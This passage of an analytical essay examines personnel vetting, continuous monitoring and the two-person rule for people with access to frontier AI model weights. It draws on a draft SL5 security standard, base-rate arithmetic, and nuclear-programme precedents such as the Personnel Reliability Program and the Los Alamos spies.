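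The difference between checks every 18 months and every 13 is surprisingly small, given how much more a custodian could do than an ordinary employee. Even at SenL-5, someone who got into serious debt a week after passing a check could work for more than a year before the next one. Most known insiders became threats after they were hired, so monitoring between checks probably matters more than how often the checks happen.

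At the lower levels, monitoring means periodic checks of criminal records and audits of accounts. At SenL-5, the company closely monitors what custodians do on the systems they handle. If it sees a worrying sign, it may screen the person again early or suspend their access. The team that handles such cases includes personnel and legal staff as well as security staff. This broader membership makes sense because NIST points to evidence that some insider crimes follow open resentment and quarrels with colleagues, which a manager may notice before any software detects a problem. NIST also warns that using personnel records to identify such risks could raise serious privacy concerns.

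Any operation on the weights needs approval from two people, at least one of them a custodian. The company decides which other actions need two approvals. It can enforce the rule by splitting a cryptographic key between two people, so that neither can use it alone. NIST advises companies to consider rotating these duties, since two people who always work together have more opportunity to collude.

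Outside developers who work on these systems also get sensitivity levels, which partly addresses Yudkowsky's complaint about mixing screened people with unscreened ones.

### Three requests for access

Suppose that Heron's developer has adopted the draft, and three people ask for access on the same morning.

The first is an interpretability researcher who studies Heron's inner workings. Her programs have to read the weights directly, and the draft puts this kind of work inside the enclaves. A separate document defines the levels exactly, but SenL-4 is a reasonable guess for someone who uses the weights without being responsible for them. She would fill in the disclosure form and sit for an interview, and the company would interview her referees. She would have to report her foreign contacts, give notice when she travelled and accept limits on outside work.

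Even after all this, she could enter a Red Zone only if a SenL-5 holder stayed with her the whole time, and the company would log what she did. She couldn't try out code inside the enclave as she wrote it, as researchers often do in this kind of work. She would have to write it elsewhere on the closed network, wait for it to be tested and signed, and then run it on the weights. If her experiment counted as an operation on the weights, one of the two people who approved it would have to be a custodian.

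A supplier's data-centre technician wants to replace a failed chip. He has no account on any of the company's computers, but he would have physical access to the machines that store Heron. The draft requires a SenL-5 holder to escort him throughout and the company to record his work. To let him in without an escort, the company would have to clear him to SenL-5, which requires a lot of vetting for a job like his.

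An escort protects the company only if she knows enough about the hardware to tell a repair from sabotage. Thiergart and colleagues point out that current commercial AI chips don't themselves protect against physical attacks, and that it will take years to design chips that do.

The custodian would be at SenL-5, the level for his job. He would complete the same form and interviews as the researcher, then be screened again every 13 months. The company would watch his work closely, and his obligations would continue after he left. In return, he could enter Red Zones without an escort and help approve operations on the weights.

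He still couldn't act alone, because two authorised people must be present in a Red Zone at all times and a second person must approve anything he does with the weights. The draft doesn't specify whether the second person in the room must also hold SenL-5, but presumably they must, since a visitor would be poorly placed to check the actions of her own escort.

The escort rule would affect many more people than these three. Every computer that can reach a covered model has to be in a Red Zone, and everyone in a Red Zone needs either SenL-5 or an escort. The developer could perhaps clear Heron's fifty engineers to SenL-5. If it also wanted two thousand employees to use Heron, it would have to clear them all, escort them all day, or keep most of them away from the model. Clearing everyone would mean about 150 new screenings a month, compared with about four for the engineers alone.

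Nevo expected the strictest rules at SL5 to affect only small groups. Under the March draft, that would be true only if few people used the model. Restricting use to a few people may suit the company that Thiergart and colleagues have in mind, where AI does most of the research, but not today's companies. It would also make it harder to find faults that small tests miss, as wide use by staff did with Claude Mythos Preview.

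The biologist who needs Heron without its safeguards would also have to work under escort. But the draft has no separate rule for versions without safeguards, and an escort who isn't a biologist may not recognise a dangerous answer on her screen.

Thiergart and colleagues rely on a separate document, the Sensitivity Levels Framework of November 2025, for the exact definitions of the levels, the criteria for accepting or rejecting someone, the monitoring methods and the point at which a warning sign leads to action. An applicant could not tell from the standard alone whether a large debt, an old conviction or close relatives in China would disqualify him.

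The framework also allows people provisional access before their checks are complete if the company takes extra precautions. This will matter most when a new model is ready for its first test but many of the testers are still waiting for their interviews.

### Whether a company can vet against a state

Thiergart and colleagues describe their scheme as the strongest version of a government clearance that private companies could feasibly run. They doubt that it is enough, and the first open question they list is whether private vetting can ever suffice for SL5 or whether the government has to take part.

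The doubt seems justified, because a capable intelligence service can send a candidate whose degree, jobs and referees are all genuine, and a private check will confirm them. A government agency might know something about the candidate from its own sources, but the company has no right to see it. Thiergart and colleagues argue that this makes dual authorisation especially important, since it still gives some protection after vetting has failed.

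The task force also lists practical problems. It has no agreed way to vet people who aren't American citizens, or staff in offices abroad, to an equivalent standard. This is a serious gap, because the field recruits so many of its researchers from other countries. Privacy laws in California and Illinois may restrict the monitoring that the higher levels require. The company's own chief security officer, or a site security manager, would certify that its rooms meet the standard, and the task force isn't sure that this self-certification means much.

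The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, apparently a later wording of the rule, gives companies two options. One is a formal partnership in which government agencies investigate staff and decide who passes. The task force expects this to give the strongest assurance, but the government would have to agree and Congress might have to pass a new law. The other is the private scheme of sensitivity levels, which a company can set up by itself, but information from the government would improve it considerably.

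A partnership with the government would let the company benefit from records it can't see. It wouldn't do much about people who turn against their employer after being vetted, as Snowden did. It would also give officials a say in who a private company may employ on its most important work. Since no company can make the government take part, it's probably sensible to start the private scheme now and treat federal help as an addition.

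The newer wording also focuses on people with unescorted access to the enclaves, whereas the March draft requires SenL-5 for unescorted access to any Red Zone. If the task force applies this change throughout the standard, most of Heron's two thousand users could avoid the strictest checks.

The six-month timetable is another reason to start vetting early. A company can build a shielded room and leave it empty until it is needed, but if it starts vetting its researchers only when it decides to move to SL5, any who fail the vetting in the fifth month will leave with everything they have learned.

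### A national sprint

In 2025, Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposed that the American government prepare much of what AI companies would need to reach that level. The White House would coordinate a two- to three-year programme covering hardware, software, staff, buildings and shared security operations. Nevo doesn't expect the market to achieve this without the government, because a company bears only a fraction of the harm if someone steals or corrupts its model. A company that spends heavily on security when its rivals don't also risks falling behind them.

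Nevo wants the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, to work with the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency to design a screening process for people with access to sensitive systems. The process would have to be quick enough not to seriously disrupt hiring. He thinks it may need exceptions to employment law, and he cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules as a precedent. Like AI companies, most nuclear power stations are private businesses, so the comparison avoids some of the objections to treating AI companies like weapons laboratories.

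Nevo combines screening with other safeguards. Every route to the weights would have to resist copying, and also changes made by one person acting alone, even an insider. Employees would have a clear way to tell the government about threats and suspicious approaches. People who could undermine a system's security single-handedly might eventually get special protection. A perfect two-person rule would leave no such people, so Nevo seems to assume that some gaps will remain.

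Perhaps the most useful part of the plan is a series of test attacks on the companies' defences. Every three months, teams led by the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would try to break into the most important AI systems, sometimes with an insider's login. This would show whether logging, limits on copying and the two-person rule work against an untrustworthy insider. The results would be much better evidence than another round of interviews, although a company would learn little about whether its vetting had kept the right people out.

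The most expensive part is government-owned data centres at SL5, which would cost tens of billions of dollars. Private partners would help run them, as they do at the Department of Energy's national laboratories, and only vetted people who needed access for their work could enter. Smaller prototypes would be built first to run finished models, but not train new ones. They could house a model found after training to need much stronger protection.

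That would help a developer whose early test revealed a dangerous capability. If Heron proved unexpectedly good at designing pathogens, the developer could move it to a secure site within days instead of having to build one. The developer would still have to find and delete every other copy, including the snapshots saved during training.

Nevo argues that preparing for SL5 needn't slow AI progress, since nobody has to use the tools until they are necessary. This is convincing for hardware and buildings but less so for vetting, because staff have to fill in forms and sit through interviews long before the company needs the result.

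### Where experts ranked vetting

Specialists who compared vetting with other ways of improving AI security did not rank it near the top. For *AI Security Priorities* (July 2026), researchers interviewed more than twenty leaders from industry, government and civil society, then held a workshop. Participants scored possible areas of work for importance and cost-effectiveness. Specialists then wrote a chapter on each priority.

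The agenda includes vetting designed for people with access to sensitive AI abilities among the measures that need cooperation between companies and the government, on the grounds that no single company can handle threats from states. But vetting is not among the ten areas that participants rated most important, or the six that scored highest for cost-effectiveness. A national strategy to deter theft and sabotage ranked first for importance, followed by better sharing of information about threats and incidents. The top ten also included hardware that shields model weights while a model is running and tamper-resistant modules to store them.

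The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted were more worried about human spying than about any other threat to research secrets. But much of what worried them was careless talk, at conferences or over dinner, by employees who meant no harm. Background checks don't find people like that. Training does more, and so does limiting each employee's access to information, because people can't reveal what they don't know.

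The ranking is also a poor measure of how much protection vetting provides. Participants judged where new work would help most, and some may have left vetting out because they thought companies already knew how to do it. With only about twenty people interviewed, replacing a few of them could have changed the order.

The experts also overlap a good deal. Nevo wrote the sprint proposal and co-wrote *AI Security Priorities* and both RAND studies. Phil Venables, former head of security at Google Cloud, contributed to the 2024 study, the draft standard and *AI Security Priorities*. Such people are worth consulting, but agreement among these documents is weaker evidence than agreement among separate groups.

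*AI Security Priorities* also discloses in detail the financial interests of some of its authors. Three work for Irregular, a firm that AI companies and governments pay to test and audit their security, and two of those three are co-founders with shares in it. Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop, and the firm may profit if people follow the recommendations, according to the disclosure. A fourth author co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring AI agents.

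Several of the areas that ranked above vetting are closely related to these businesses. Specifications for testing by simulated attack came second for cost-effectiveness, auditing protocols came seventh for importance, and a risk framework for AI agents scored well on both lists. This overlap doesn't show bias, since the participants did the scoring and RAND had independent reviewers check for it. But any bias would more likely have lowered vetting's rank than raised it, because none of the four authors declared an interest in selling background checks.

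## What calculation shows about screening and the two-person rule

Arithmetic gives a better idea of what vetting can achieve than expert rankings do. Hostile insiders are rare, so even a fairly good test flags many more loyal people than hostile ones. This base-rate problem affects every method of looking for hostile staff, from background checks to software that monitors for odd behaviour.

### Why most people who fail are loyal

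Bayes' rule gives the chance that someone who fails a test really is hostile. In words, it is the number of hostile people who fail, divided by the number of all people who fail. With H for hostile, L for loyal and F for failing, the rule is:

P(H | F) = P(F | H) × P(H) / [P(F | H) × P(H) + P(F | L) × P(L)]

The bar means "given", so P(F | H) is the chance that a hostile person fails the test. P(H) is the base rate, the proportion of people who are hostile. When that proportion is tiny, nearly everyone who fails is loyal, unless the test almost never fails a loyal person.

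The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) works this out for lie detectors, which American agencies use to screen staff. Its example has 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. The examiners can set a high threshold or a low one, at which slight signs of deception are enough to fail someone.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
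| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Chance that someone who fails is a spy | About 1 in 200 | About 1 in 20 |

To catch most of the spies, the examiners have to fail about 1,600 people, nearly all of them loyal. The high threshold fails few loyal employees but lets eight of the ten spies through. It classifies more than 99.5% of people correctly, while passing everyone without a test would be correct for 99.9%. Geer (2018) remarks about security software that accuracy means little in a search for rare events.

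These figures assume an accuracy of 0.90, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, which the council thought was higher than the research supports. All 57 studies behind its estimates dealt with specific incidents, usually mock crimes, where the examiner can ask about one particular act. Screening questions are vaguer, and someone asked whether she ever revealed classified information may honestly not be sure. A foreign intelligence service might also train its agents to control the bodily responses that the polygraph measures, in which case the most dangerous people would be among the most likely to pass.

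The council concluded that the polygraph was too inaccurate for agencies to rely on in screening staff. It still expected some benefit from deterrence and from admissions by people who believe the machine works.

### A list of 152 names

The same arithmetic applies to background checks as to polygraphs. Suppose an AI developer has 3,000 staff, of whom 1 in 1,000 is hostile. Its screening catches 60% of the hostile staff and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. These numbers are assumptions chosen to show how the calculation works, not estimates for any real company.

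The developer then has three hostile employees, and the screening flags 1.8 of them on average. It also flags about 150 of the 2,997 loyal ones. Each of the roughly 152 people flagged therefore has about a 1 in 84 chance of being hostile.

The company can't reasonably dismiss everyone on the list, because it would lose 150 loyal people to remove two hostile ones. It would probably still employ the third, so it can't treat everyone else as safe either. But it can look closely at the 152 people on the list much more easily than at all 3,000, and it can postpone their access to the most sensitive systems in the meantime. The National Research Council similarly advised agencies to use a failed polygraph only as a trigger for detailed investigation, not as grounds for action against the employee.

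False flags matter less when the company screens applicants, because turning away 5% of good candidates does less damage than dismissing 5% of the staff. But this assumes there are plenty of other good candidates, which isn't true for the most senior research jobs.

Cutting wrongful flags from 5% to 0.5% would make the list much more useful, because about 1 in 9 people on it would be hostile. If the screen instead caught every hostile employee but still wrongly flagged 5% of the others, only 1 in 51 people on the list would be hostile. This second screen would protect the company better, though, if someone had the time and skill to investigate all 153 people on its list properly.

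Doctors often follow a rough screening test with a more accurate one. The council found no such follow-up test for the polygraph. Suppose the developer has another check that is no better than the first but relies on different evidence. Applied to the 152 people, it would leave about nine names, one of them probably hostile. An investigator could work through that list in a week or two. But the two checks together would catch only 36% of hostile staff, because a spy escapes by passing either one. The council saw good theoretical reasons for combining tests in sequence but found no serious research on whether it works.

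Continuous vetting can build up evidence in the same way. In this example, a hostile employee is 12 times as likely as a loyal one to be flagged, so each flag multiplies the odds that someone is hostile by 12. The chance is 1 in 84 after one flag, about 1 in 8 after two and 63% after three. In *Knowing Who to Watch*, Chivers, Clark and colleagues suggest a similar approach for insiders who work slowly and whose actions are lost among false alarms. They would keep a long-term estimate for each person instead of judging each event separately.

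The multiplication works only if the flags have separate causes. An employee going through a divorce may run up debts, quarrel with his manager and stay in the office until midnight. Because these three flags share one innocent cause, they are little stronger as evidence than one. Frequent checks also produce more false alarms. If the developer ran its 5% screen every month and flagged loyal employees purely by chance, 46% of them would be flagged at least once within a year. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the dilemma that false alarms create for software that looks for hackers: acting on every signal is expensive, but ignoring the signals makes the system useless.

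The result depends heavily on the base rate of hostile employees, which nobody knows for AI companies. If 1 in 100 employees were hostile, about 1 in 9 people on the list would be too. If 1 in 10,000 were hostile, the share on the list would be about 1 in 830. If foreign intelligence services try as hard to get into AI companies as Aschenbrenner expects, the base rate may be at the high end of this range. That would make screening more worthwhile, although professional spies are better than most people at passing it.

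### Fewer people with access

In this example, reducing the number of people with access helps more than screening does. If each person independently has a chance p of being hostile, the chance that at least one of n people is hostile is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At the same assumed rate of 1 in 1,000, this is about 95% for 3,000 people and about 6% for 60.

| People with access | Without screening | If only people who pass the screen get access |
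|---|---|---|
| All staff (3,000, or about 2,850 after screening) | 95% | 70% |
| 60 | 6% | 2.5% |

Screening everyone still leaves a 70% chance that at least one hostile person has access. Limiting access to 60 people chosen at random, without screening, lowers it to 6%. This supports Nevo's view that the strictest rules should apply to small groups, and it is a reason not to spend most of a security budget on checking everyone. The sensitivity levels in the draft SL5 standard similarly reserve the strictest checks for custodians of the weights.

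However, the 6% figure assumes that hostile people are no more likely than anyone else to end up in the small group. A spy who wants the weights will apply for the jobs that involve them, volunteer for the right project and work hard to win the trust of whoever chooses the 60. If the company chose at random, each employee would have a 2% chance of being chosen. If hostile employees can each raise their chance to 20%, the chance of at least one hostile person in the group rises from 6% to about 45%. A foreign service can also wait until the company has chosen its 60 and then try to bribe or threaten one of them. For both reasons, a company should distrust its own low figure and keep the list of names confidential.

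Shrinking the group is less effective against carelessness than against hostility, because carelessness is much more common. If 1 person in 50 makes a serious security mistake each year (again an invented figure), a group of 60 still has a 70% chance of at least one such mistake in a year. A smaller group makes fewer mistakes, but the company should expect some and needs systems that can withstand them.

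### When the second person isn't a separate check

In theory, the two-person rule is very strong. If 1 person in 1,000 is hostile and partners are independent, the chance that both members of a given pair are hostile is one in a million. A lone spy who needs a colleague's approval would find a willing partner only once in a thousand attempts.

That assumes the colleague reads what he approves. Suppose instead that he approves 20% of requests unread, and always refuses a hostile request when he does read it. A hostile request then succeeds about one time in five, so the rule reduces the danger by a factor of five instead of a thousand. Almost all the remaining danger comes from inattention rather than from a second spy, so sending approvers fewer requests might help a lot, while more vetting would make hardly any difference.

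What happens after a refusal also matters. If the spy can try again, three attempts give her about a 49% chance of success. If the company investigates every suspicious request, she faces an 80% chance of exposure at the first attempt, which may deter her.

She may also be able to choose her partner. Among 60 people with access, the chance that at least two are hostile is about 1 in 600, far higher than one in a million. Among 3,000 people it is about 80%. Two agents of the same foreign service might know about each other and approve each other's requests. A developer can prevent this by assigning the second person at random. The rule is also much more effective if few people have access.

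Nuclear Regulatory Commission guidance on estimating human error in power stations deals with similar problems. The chance of two failures together is P(A) × P(B | A), where P(B | A) is the chance of the second failure given the first. This equals P(A) × P(B) only if the failures are independent. A checker who stands at an operator's shoulder, knows and trusts him, and uses no form is likely to repeat his mistake. The guidance gives a third or fourth checker even less credit unless the analyst can justify more. It also warns analysts not to accept a chance below about 1 in 100,000 for two errors together unless they have good reason to think the errors are independent. A claim that the chance of two partners both being hostile is one in a million deserves at least as much suspicion.

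A case in training material from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shows how two honest people can miss the same error. In November 1991 a physicist at an American hospital picked up the wrong patient's chart and programmed a radiation machine from it. He and a doctor then carefully checked the machine's printout against the chart, but the two matched because both men were using the same wrong chart. After treatment had begun, an observer asked how long it would take, and the two men gave different answers. The doctor rechecked the chart and found the error.

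Two people approving access to model weights could easily make the same kind of mistake. If the requester writes a summary and her colleague reads only that, he has nothing to check it against. He needs to look at something she didn't prepare, such as the code that will run.

### How extra safeguards can make things worse

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, warned that this could make the sites less secure. Extra guards are a form of redundancy, the engineering practice of having several components that can do the same job in case one fails. Sagan described three ways redundancy can backfire: failures with a common cause, shirked responsibility and overconfidence.

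Sagan's example of a common cause, reprinted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*, is an aircraft engine. An extra engine can keep the plane flying if the others stop, but it can also catch fire and destroy the plane. Sagan assumes that 40% of engine failures destroy the plane. If each engine also has a 10% chance of failing, an unrealistically high figure that keeps the sums simple, a plane with one engine has a 10% chance of crashing. With two engines the chance falls to about 8%, but with three it rises to nearly 12%.

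An extra guard can turn out to be working for the attackers. Guards committed 41% of the insider thefts recorded at non-nuclear guarded sites in one database, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*. A company should therefore count the people who check its staff among its insiders. The figure doesn't show that guards are less honest than other people, because they have unusually good opportunities to steal.

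Matthew Bunn, a specialist in nuclear security, replied in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004) that more guards can also make a traitor less dangerous. One traitor among five guards could decide a fight with three attackers, but one among twenty probably could not. Larger groups also have enough people for a two-person rule. This is a good answer for guards but a weaker one for people who can copy model weights, because nineteen loyal colleagues do nothing to limit the damage once the twentieth has taken a copy. Sagan's warning therefore applies more strongly to an AI developer that adds people with direct access, and less to one that adds approvers who can refuse a request but cannot reach the weights.

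People shirk because, unlike engines, they know that they have a backup. An employee who submits a request may take less care because a colleague will check it, and the colleague may approve it quickly because the employee is usually careful. Sagan's model starts with a single guard who is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Protection is then highest with two guards and falls to zero with six.

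Bunn showed how much this depends on the assumptions. If each new guard instead reduces his colleagues' effectiveness to 85% of what it was, protection keeps improving up to five guards and then declines only slowly. If he reduces it to 95%, protection rises to almost 100% and stays there for any likely number of guards. No public evidence showed which assumption was right. Bunn added that hiring in a hurry may weaken background checks, a risk that would also apply to any AI developer that expands its security team quickly after an incident.

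A computer simulation by Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, supported Sagan on common causes and shirking. In an earlier version, security first improved as managers hired guards, then got worse as more infiltrators joined. But Ghaffarzadegan assumed that managers' capacity to supervise guards stayed fixed however many they hired, so the model shows only what happens when supervision doesn't keep up with hiring. Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, thought the original argument exaggerated the dangers of redundancy.

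Sagan's third problem is overconfidence, which leads people to take greater risks because they trust the backup. He cites the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after cold weather weakened the main and backup rubber seals in a rocket booster and both failed. Engineers had worried about the main seal the night before the launch. Four senior managers at the company that built the booster first wanted to postpone, but changed their minds when an official reminded them that there was a second seal.

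The National Research Council feared that trust in the polygraph would lead agencies to relax their other precautions. If that happened, a screen that caught some spies could still leave an organisation less safe than before. An AI developer could make the same mistake by giving more people access because it has vetted them, or by running a riskier test because someone will read the logs.

Bunn's remedy was to collect evidence from the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already ran. A developer can collect similar evidence much more cheaply by having its security team submit requests that an attentive colleague ought to refuse, then counting how many go through. A few dozen of these would show whether colleagues approve closer to 2% or 20% of requests unread, which makes a tenfold difference to what the two-person rule achieves.

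## What nuclear and biological programmes show

For decades, armed forces and weapons laboratories have vetted their staff and made them work in pairs. This is the closest thing to a long trial of the controls now proposed for AI, and it has produced detailed rules, some statistics and several well-documented failures.

### How the American military certifies people

The American armed forces run the Personnel Reliability Program, which certifies people as fit to work with nuclear weapons and suspends them when doubts arise. Under the Department of Defense's manual for the program, *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), commanders alone are accountable for whether their people are fit for duty. A certifying official decides each case, but a reviewing official, who has already screened the certifying official, must agree before anyone loses certification permanently.

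The unit first decides which jobs need certification, based on whether the job gives access to a weapon and whether the person has the technical knowledge to misuse it. Missile crews and technicians who modify weapons have both, so their positions are "critical". A crane operator who moves weapons has access but not the knowledge, so that position is "controlled". Clerks and cooks without access need no certification. Units must keep certified positions to a minimum and review them every year.

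AI developers could usefully apply the same two tests. The biologist who works with the version of Heron without safeguards has both access and the knowledge to use a dangerous answer, so her job would count as a critical position.

Candidates then go through several checks. For a critical position, they need a background investigation that meets the standard for a Top Secret clearance, normally completed within the past five years. A medical officer reviews their health records, and they take a drug test. The certifying official reviews their personnel file and interviews them in person to judge whether they are dependable, emotionally stable and loyal to the United States, and whether they have a positive attitude to nuclear weapons duty. They must also be American citizens, according to the criteria in The President and the Bomb's *DOD Instruction 5210.42*. AI developers couldn't adopt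 the citizenship rule without losing many of their researchers.

If a unit needs someone before the investigation is finished, the certifying official can grant interim certification, provided the person has an older or lower clearance and has passed every other check. Entry lists and badges show guards who has interim status, and two people with that status may not form a two-person team. An AI developer that gives testers provisional access to a new model could copy this rule with little effort.

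After certification, the official must observe staff often enough to notice changes. Certified staff must report anything that might affect their own reliability or a colleague's, and they agree to let the official see their police, credit and medical records. They also undergo a new background investigation every five years. If someone normally works out of sight, a senior officer must approve a plan to compensate with extra interviews, drug tests or credit checks. Many AI researchers work partly from home, where a manager would not notice changes such as drinking during the workday.

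Suppose a missile technician hurts her back and starts taking strong painkillers. She tells the medical officer, who judges that the drug may affect her alertness and informs the certifying official. The official can suspend her from nuclear duties for up to three months, and extend the suspension three months at a time to a maximum of a year. When she stops taking the drug, she can return to those duties.

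If he decides instead that someone no longer meets the standard, he has 15 working days to give written reasons. The reviewing official looks at the case and reports the outcome within another 15 working days. A person who loses certification can return only with the approval of the head of their service or agency, and only if the original problem has gone. Someone removed for an alcohol disorder, for example, must complete treatment and a year of aftercare, then pass a psychological evaluation.

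### The Energy Department's stricter version

The Department of Energy, whose laboratories and factories design and build America's nuclear weapons, checks people more often under its Human Reliability Program than the military does. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Human Reliability Program* (2004), which the department has since amended, covers people who work with nuclear explosives or can reach large quantities of bomb material. It also covers anyone who knows the weak points in how these are protected during transport. A similar programme at an AI developer would include the security team, whose members know how someone could steal a model even if they never open one.

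Before managers add other kinds of job to the programme, they must consider whether tighter physical or administrative controls would make certification unnecessary, and use those controls if practicable. This is the right order, because reducing the number of people with access usually improves security more than screening them does.

Everyone in the programme needs the department's "Q" clearance and a new certification every 12 months, based on four reviews:

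- a supervisor's assessment of the person's conduct and reliability
- a medical assessment, which includes an interview with a psychologist
- a management evaluation, which takes in the results of random drug and alcohol tests
- a fresh look at the person's security file

Employees called for a random test have two hours to appear. After five consecutive days of sick leave, employees must see a doctor or psychologist before they resume normal duties.

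A supervisor who reasonably believes that someone has become unreliable must immediately stop them from working, bar them from areas that hold bomb material, even with an escort, and tell management within 24 hours. Written notice of the temporary removal follows within five business days. The removal alone is not a reason to cut the employee's pay, which makes supervisors more willing to act on a small doubt and employees more willing to admit a problem.

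The site's senior manager can then reinstate the person, require a step such as treatment before reinstatement, or revoke the certification. Someone who loses it has 20 working days to ask the manager to reconsider or to request a hearing before an administrative judge. They can bring a lawyer and witnesses, but they must show that the decision was clearly wrong or that the circumstances are extraordinary. The judge may not consider evidence that the person has since reformed, and must resolve any doubt against them. Either side can appeal to an under secretary at the department, who makes the final decision.

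The grounds for removal are broad, including recurring money trouble, moodiness, hostility towards authority and "any unusual conduct" that suggests unreliability. A supervisor could interpret them to cover an employee who keeps objecting to an unsafe test. An AI developer that copied the scheme would need to protect such employees separately, for instance with Hastings-Woodhouse's independent panel for dissenting staff.

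### Two people and a coded lock

Both programmes use other safeguards as well as certification. *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (Abrams, 1991) treats the stability of the people who handle nuclear weapons and effective safeguards on the weapons' use as essential to preventing accidental nuclear war. The main safeguards on use are the two-person rule and coded locks.

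American nuclear units require at least two authorised people for work on a weapon, and each must know enough to recognise when the other takes a wrong or forbidden step. The second requirement would also prevent custodians from escorting chip technicians whose work they don't understand.

A coded lock, known as a permissive action link, prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code that a higher command holds. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered these locks for American weapons stationed in Europe, some of them on allied bases. The lock doesn't depend on anyone's character, so even if vetting fails and a whole crew is disloyal, they can't simply use the weapon.

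The protection a launch code gives depends on the people who set it. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that for years the code on Minuteman missiles was eight zeros, so that it could never delay a launch. The Air Force denied this.

An AI developer can do something similar by encrypting model weights and splitting the key between two people. But a nuclear weapon stays locked nearly all the time, whereas a model has to be unlocked whenever it runs. For a model that two thousand employees use every day, the lock protects only the stored copies, and the developer has to protect the running copy in other ways. A coded lock is more useful for a model that the developer has decided not to use, or for a version without safeguards that testers need only a few days a month.

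### What removal rates can and can't tell

At its Cold War height, the Personnel Reliability Program covered more than 100,000 people. In 1992 the GAO, which audits the government for Congress, reported that the programme had permanently removed fewer than 4% of them a year over the previous several years. The reasons included substance abuse and negligence. The GAO emphasised that removal was not a punishment and that the programme encouraged people to step aside temporarily when they were under stress.

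A rate of 4% among 100,000 people would mean 4,000 removals a year, so officials clearly used their powers. But this figure doesn't show how many accidents or thefts they prevented. Hostile staff are rare, so by Bayes' rule very few of the people removed were probably hostile. Some were dangerous for other reasons. For example, a drunk technician can accidentally damage a warhead, so removing him reduces the risk. Others may have been safe people who broke a strict rule. The total also leaves out any dangerous people the programme missed.

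Figures from civil nuclear power stations are more detailed. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires their operators to test staff for drugs and alcohol. These are some of the results in the NRC's *Summary of FFD Program Performance Reports for 2005* (FFD stands for "fitness for duty"):

| Reason for the test | Tests | Positive | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before access | 79,005 | 648 | 0.82% |
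| Random | 50,286 | 147 | 0.29% |
| A specific cause for concern | 1,161 | 106 | 9.13% |

Tests prompted by a specific concern about someone were about 30 times as likely to be positive as random tests, which suggests that such concerns are good evidence. But random tests found more people in total, and presumably nobody had reported most of them. An AI developer should probably also do both, by following up on colleagues' reports and checking a random sample of the logs.

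The drug test before access found more people than the other two tests combined. Screening before access is useful for a problem as common as drug use, but it doesn't follow that it works as well for spies, who are far rarer and try harder to pass.

The share of positive tests fell between 1990 and 1991 in every category. An NRC report took this as a sign that the rule was working, while acknowledging that other factors, such as plant shutdowns, can affect the results. The rule may well have discouraged drug use, but the share would also have fallen if workers had learned how to cheat the tests.

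Removal rates have the same problem. Officials can cite a rise as evidence that they are catching more people and a fall as evidence that they are deterring more, so the rate can't show whether a programme works. An AI company that announces it has suspended 40 employees' access should get no credit for that figure alone.

Measuring prevention properly would require comparing similar sites with and without a programme, and no government will let unvetted staff handle nuclear weapons for an experiment. Comparing a site before and after a reform is also difficult, because reforms usually change several things at once. The Human Reliability Program, for example, began in 2004 as a merger of two older schemes. The Department of Energy's *Human Reliability Program* notice described the result as stronger and more effective. If incidents had fallen afterwards, nobody could have said whether the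 medical standards, the single management structure or something unrelated had caused the fall.

The Department of Energy's rule *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) would have ended the programme after five years unless officials renewed it, as part of a plan to make many of the department's regulations lapse by default. Before letting the programme lapse, the department would have had to ask the public about the costs and benefits of keeping it, and the removal figures are little help in estimating the benefits. The department withdrew the rule on 9 July 2026 after critical comments, but a parallel proposal could still bring it back, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026).

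### Two spies at Los Alamos

The Manhattan Project had guards, censors and background checks, but at least two physicists at Los Alamos still gave the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union. Vetting failed in a different way in each case.

Klaus Fuchs was a German communist who had fled to Britain in 1933. He was already passing secrets to Soviet intelligence when he came to America with a group of British scientists in 1943. Britain's security service had old reports of his politics but cleared him anyway, and the Americans accepted the British decision without investigating him themselves. In June 1945, a month before the Trinity test, he gave a courier a detailed description of the first atomic bomb.

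Officials who wanted Fuchs's skills gave too little weight to information that should have stopped him. The Americans then relied on that vetting, which they hadn't carried out and couldn't judge. AI developers do much the same when they let a contractor's staff use a model because the contractor says it has vetted them.

Theodore Hall was different because there was little to find. He joined Los Alamos from Harvard at 18. Later in 1944, on leave in New York, he contacted Soviet intelligence and offered to help because he feared what would happen if only America had the bomb. Nobody had planted or recruited him. A more thorough check might have turned up some left-wing friends, but it couldn't have revealed a decision he seems to have made only after he learned what the laboratory was building.

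Hall's case may be the more relevant one for AI. Many people at AI companies are young, care strongly about how the technology will affect the world, and learn only on the job what their employer is doing. Such a person may copy a secret out of principle, without having any debts or foreign contacts that vetting could detect.

Need-to-know rules were weaker at Los Alamos than the Army wanted, because Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, insisted that its scientists be able to discuss one another's work. This openness probably helped them finish the bomb sooner, but it let Fuchs learn about work beyond his own. Stricter compartments might have limited what he could hand over, though perhaps not by much, since he and Hall both worked on the most important part of the design.

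None of the laboratory's controls caught either man. American codebreakers identified them several years later from decrypted Soviet messages. Fuchs confessed in 1950 and spent nine years in prison. Hall never faced charges, and the public learned what he had done only in the 1990s. If the Soviet Union had used its codes more carefully, historians might now believe that vetting at Los Alamos had worked.

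### Spies who had passed the checks

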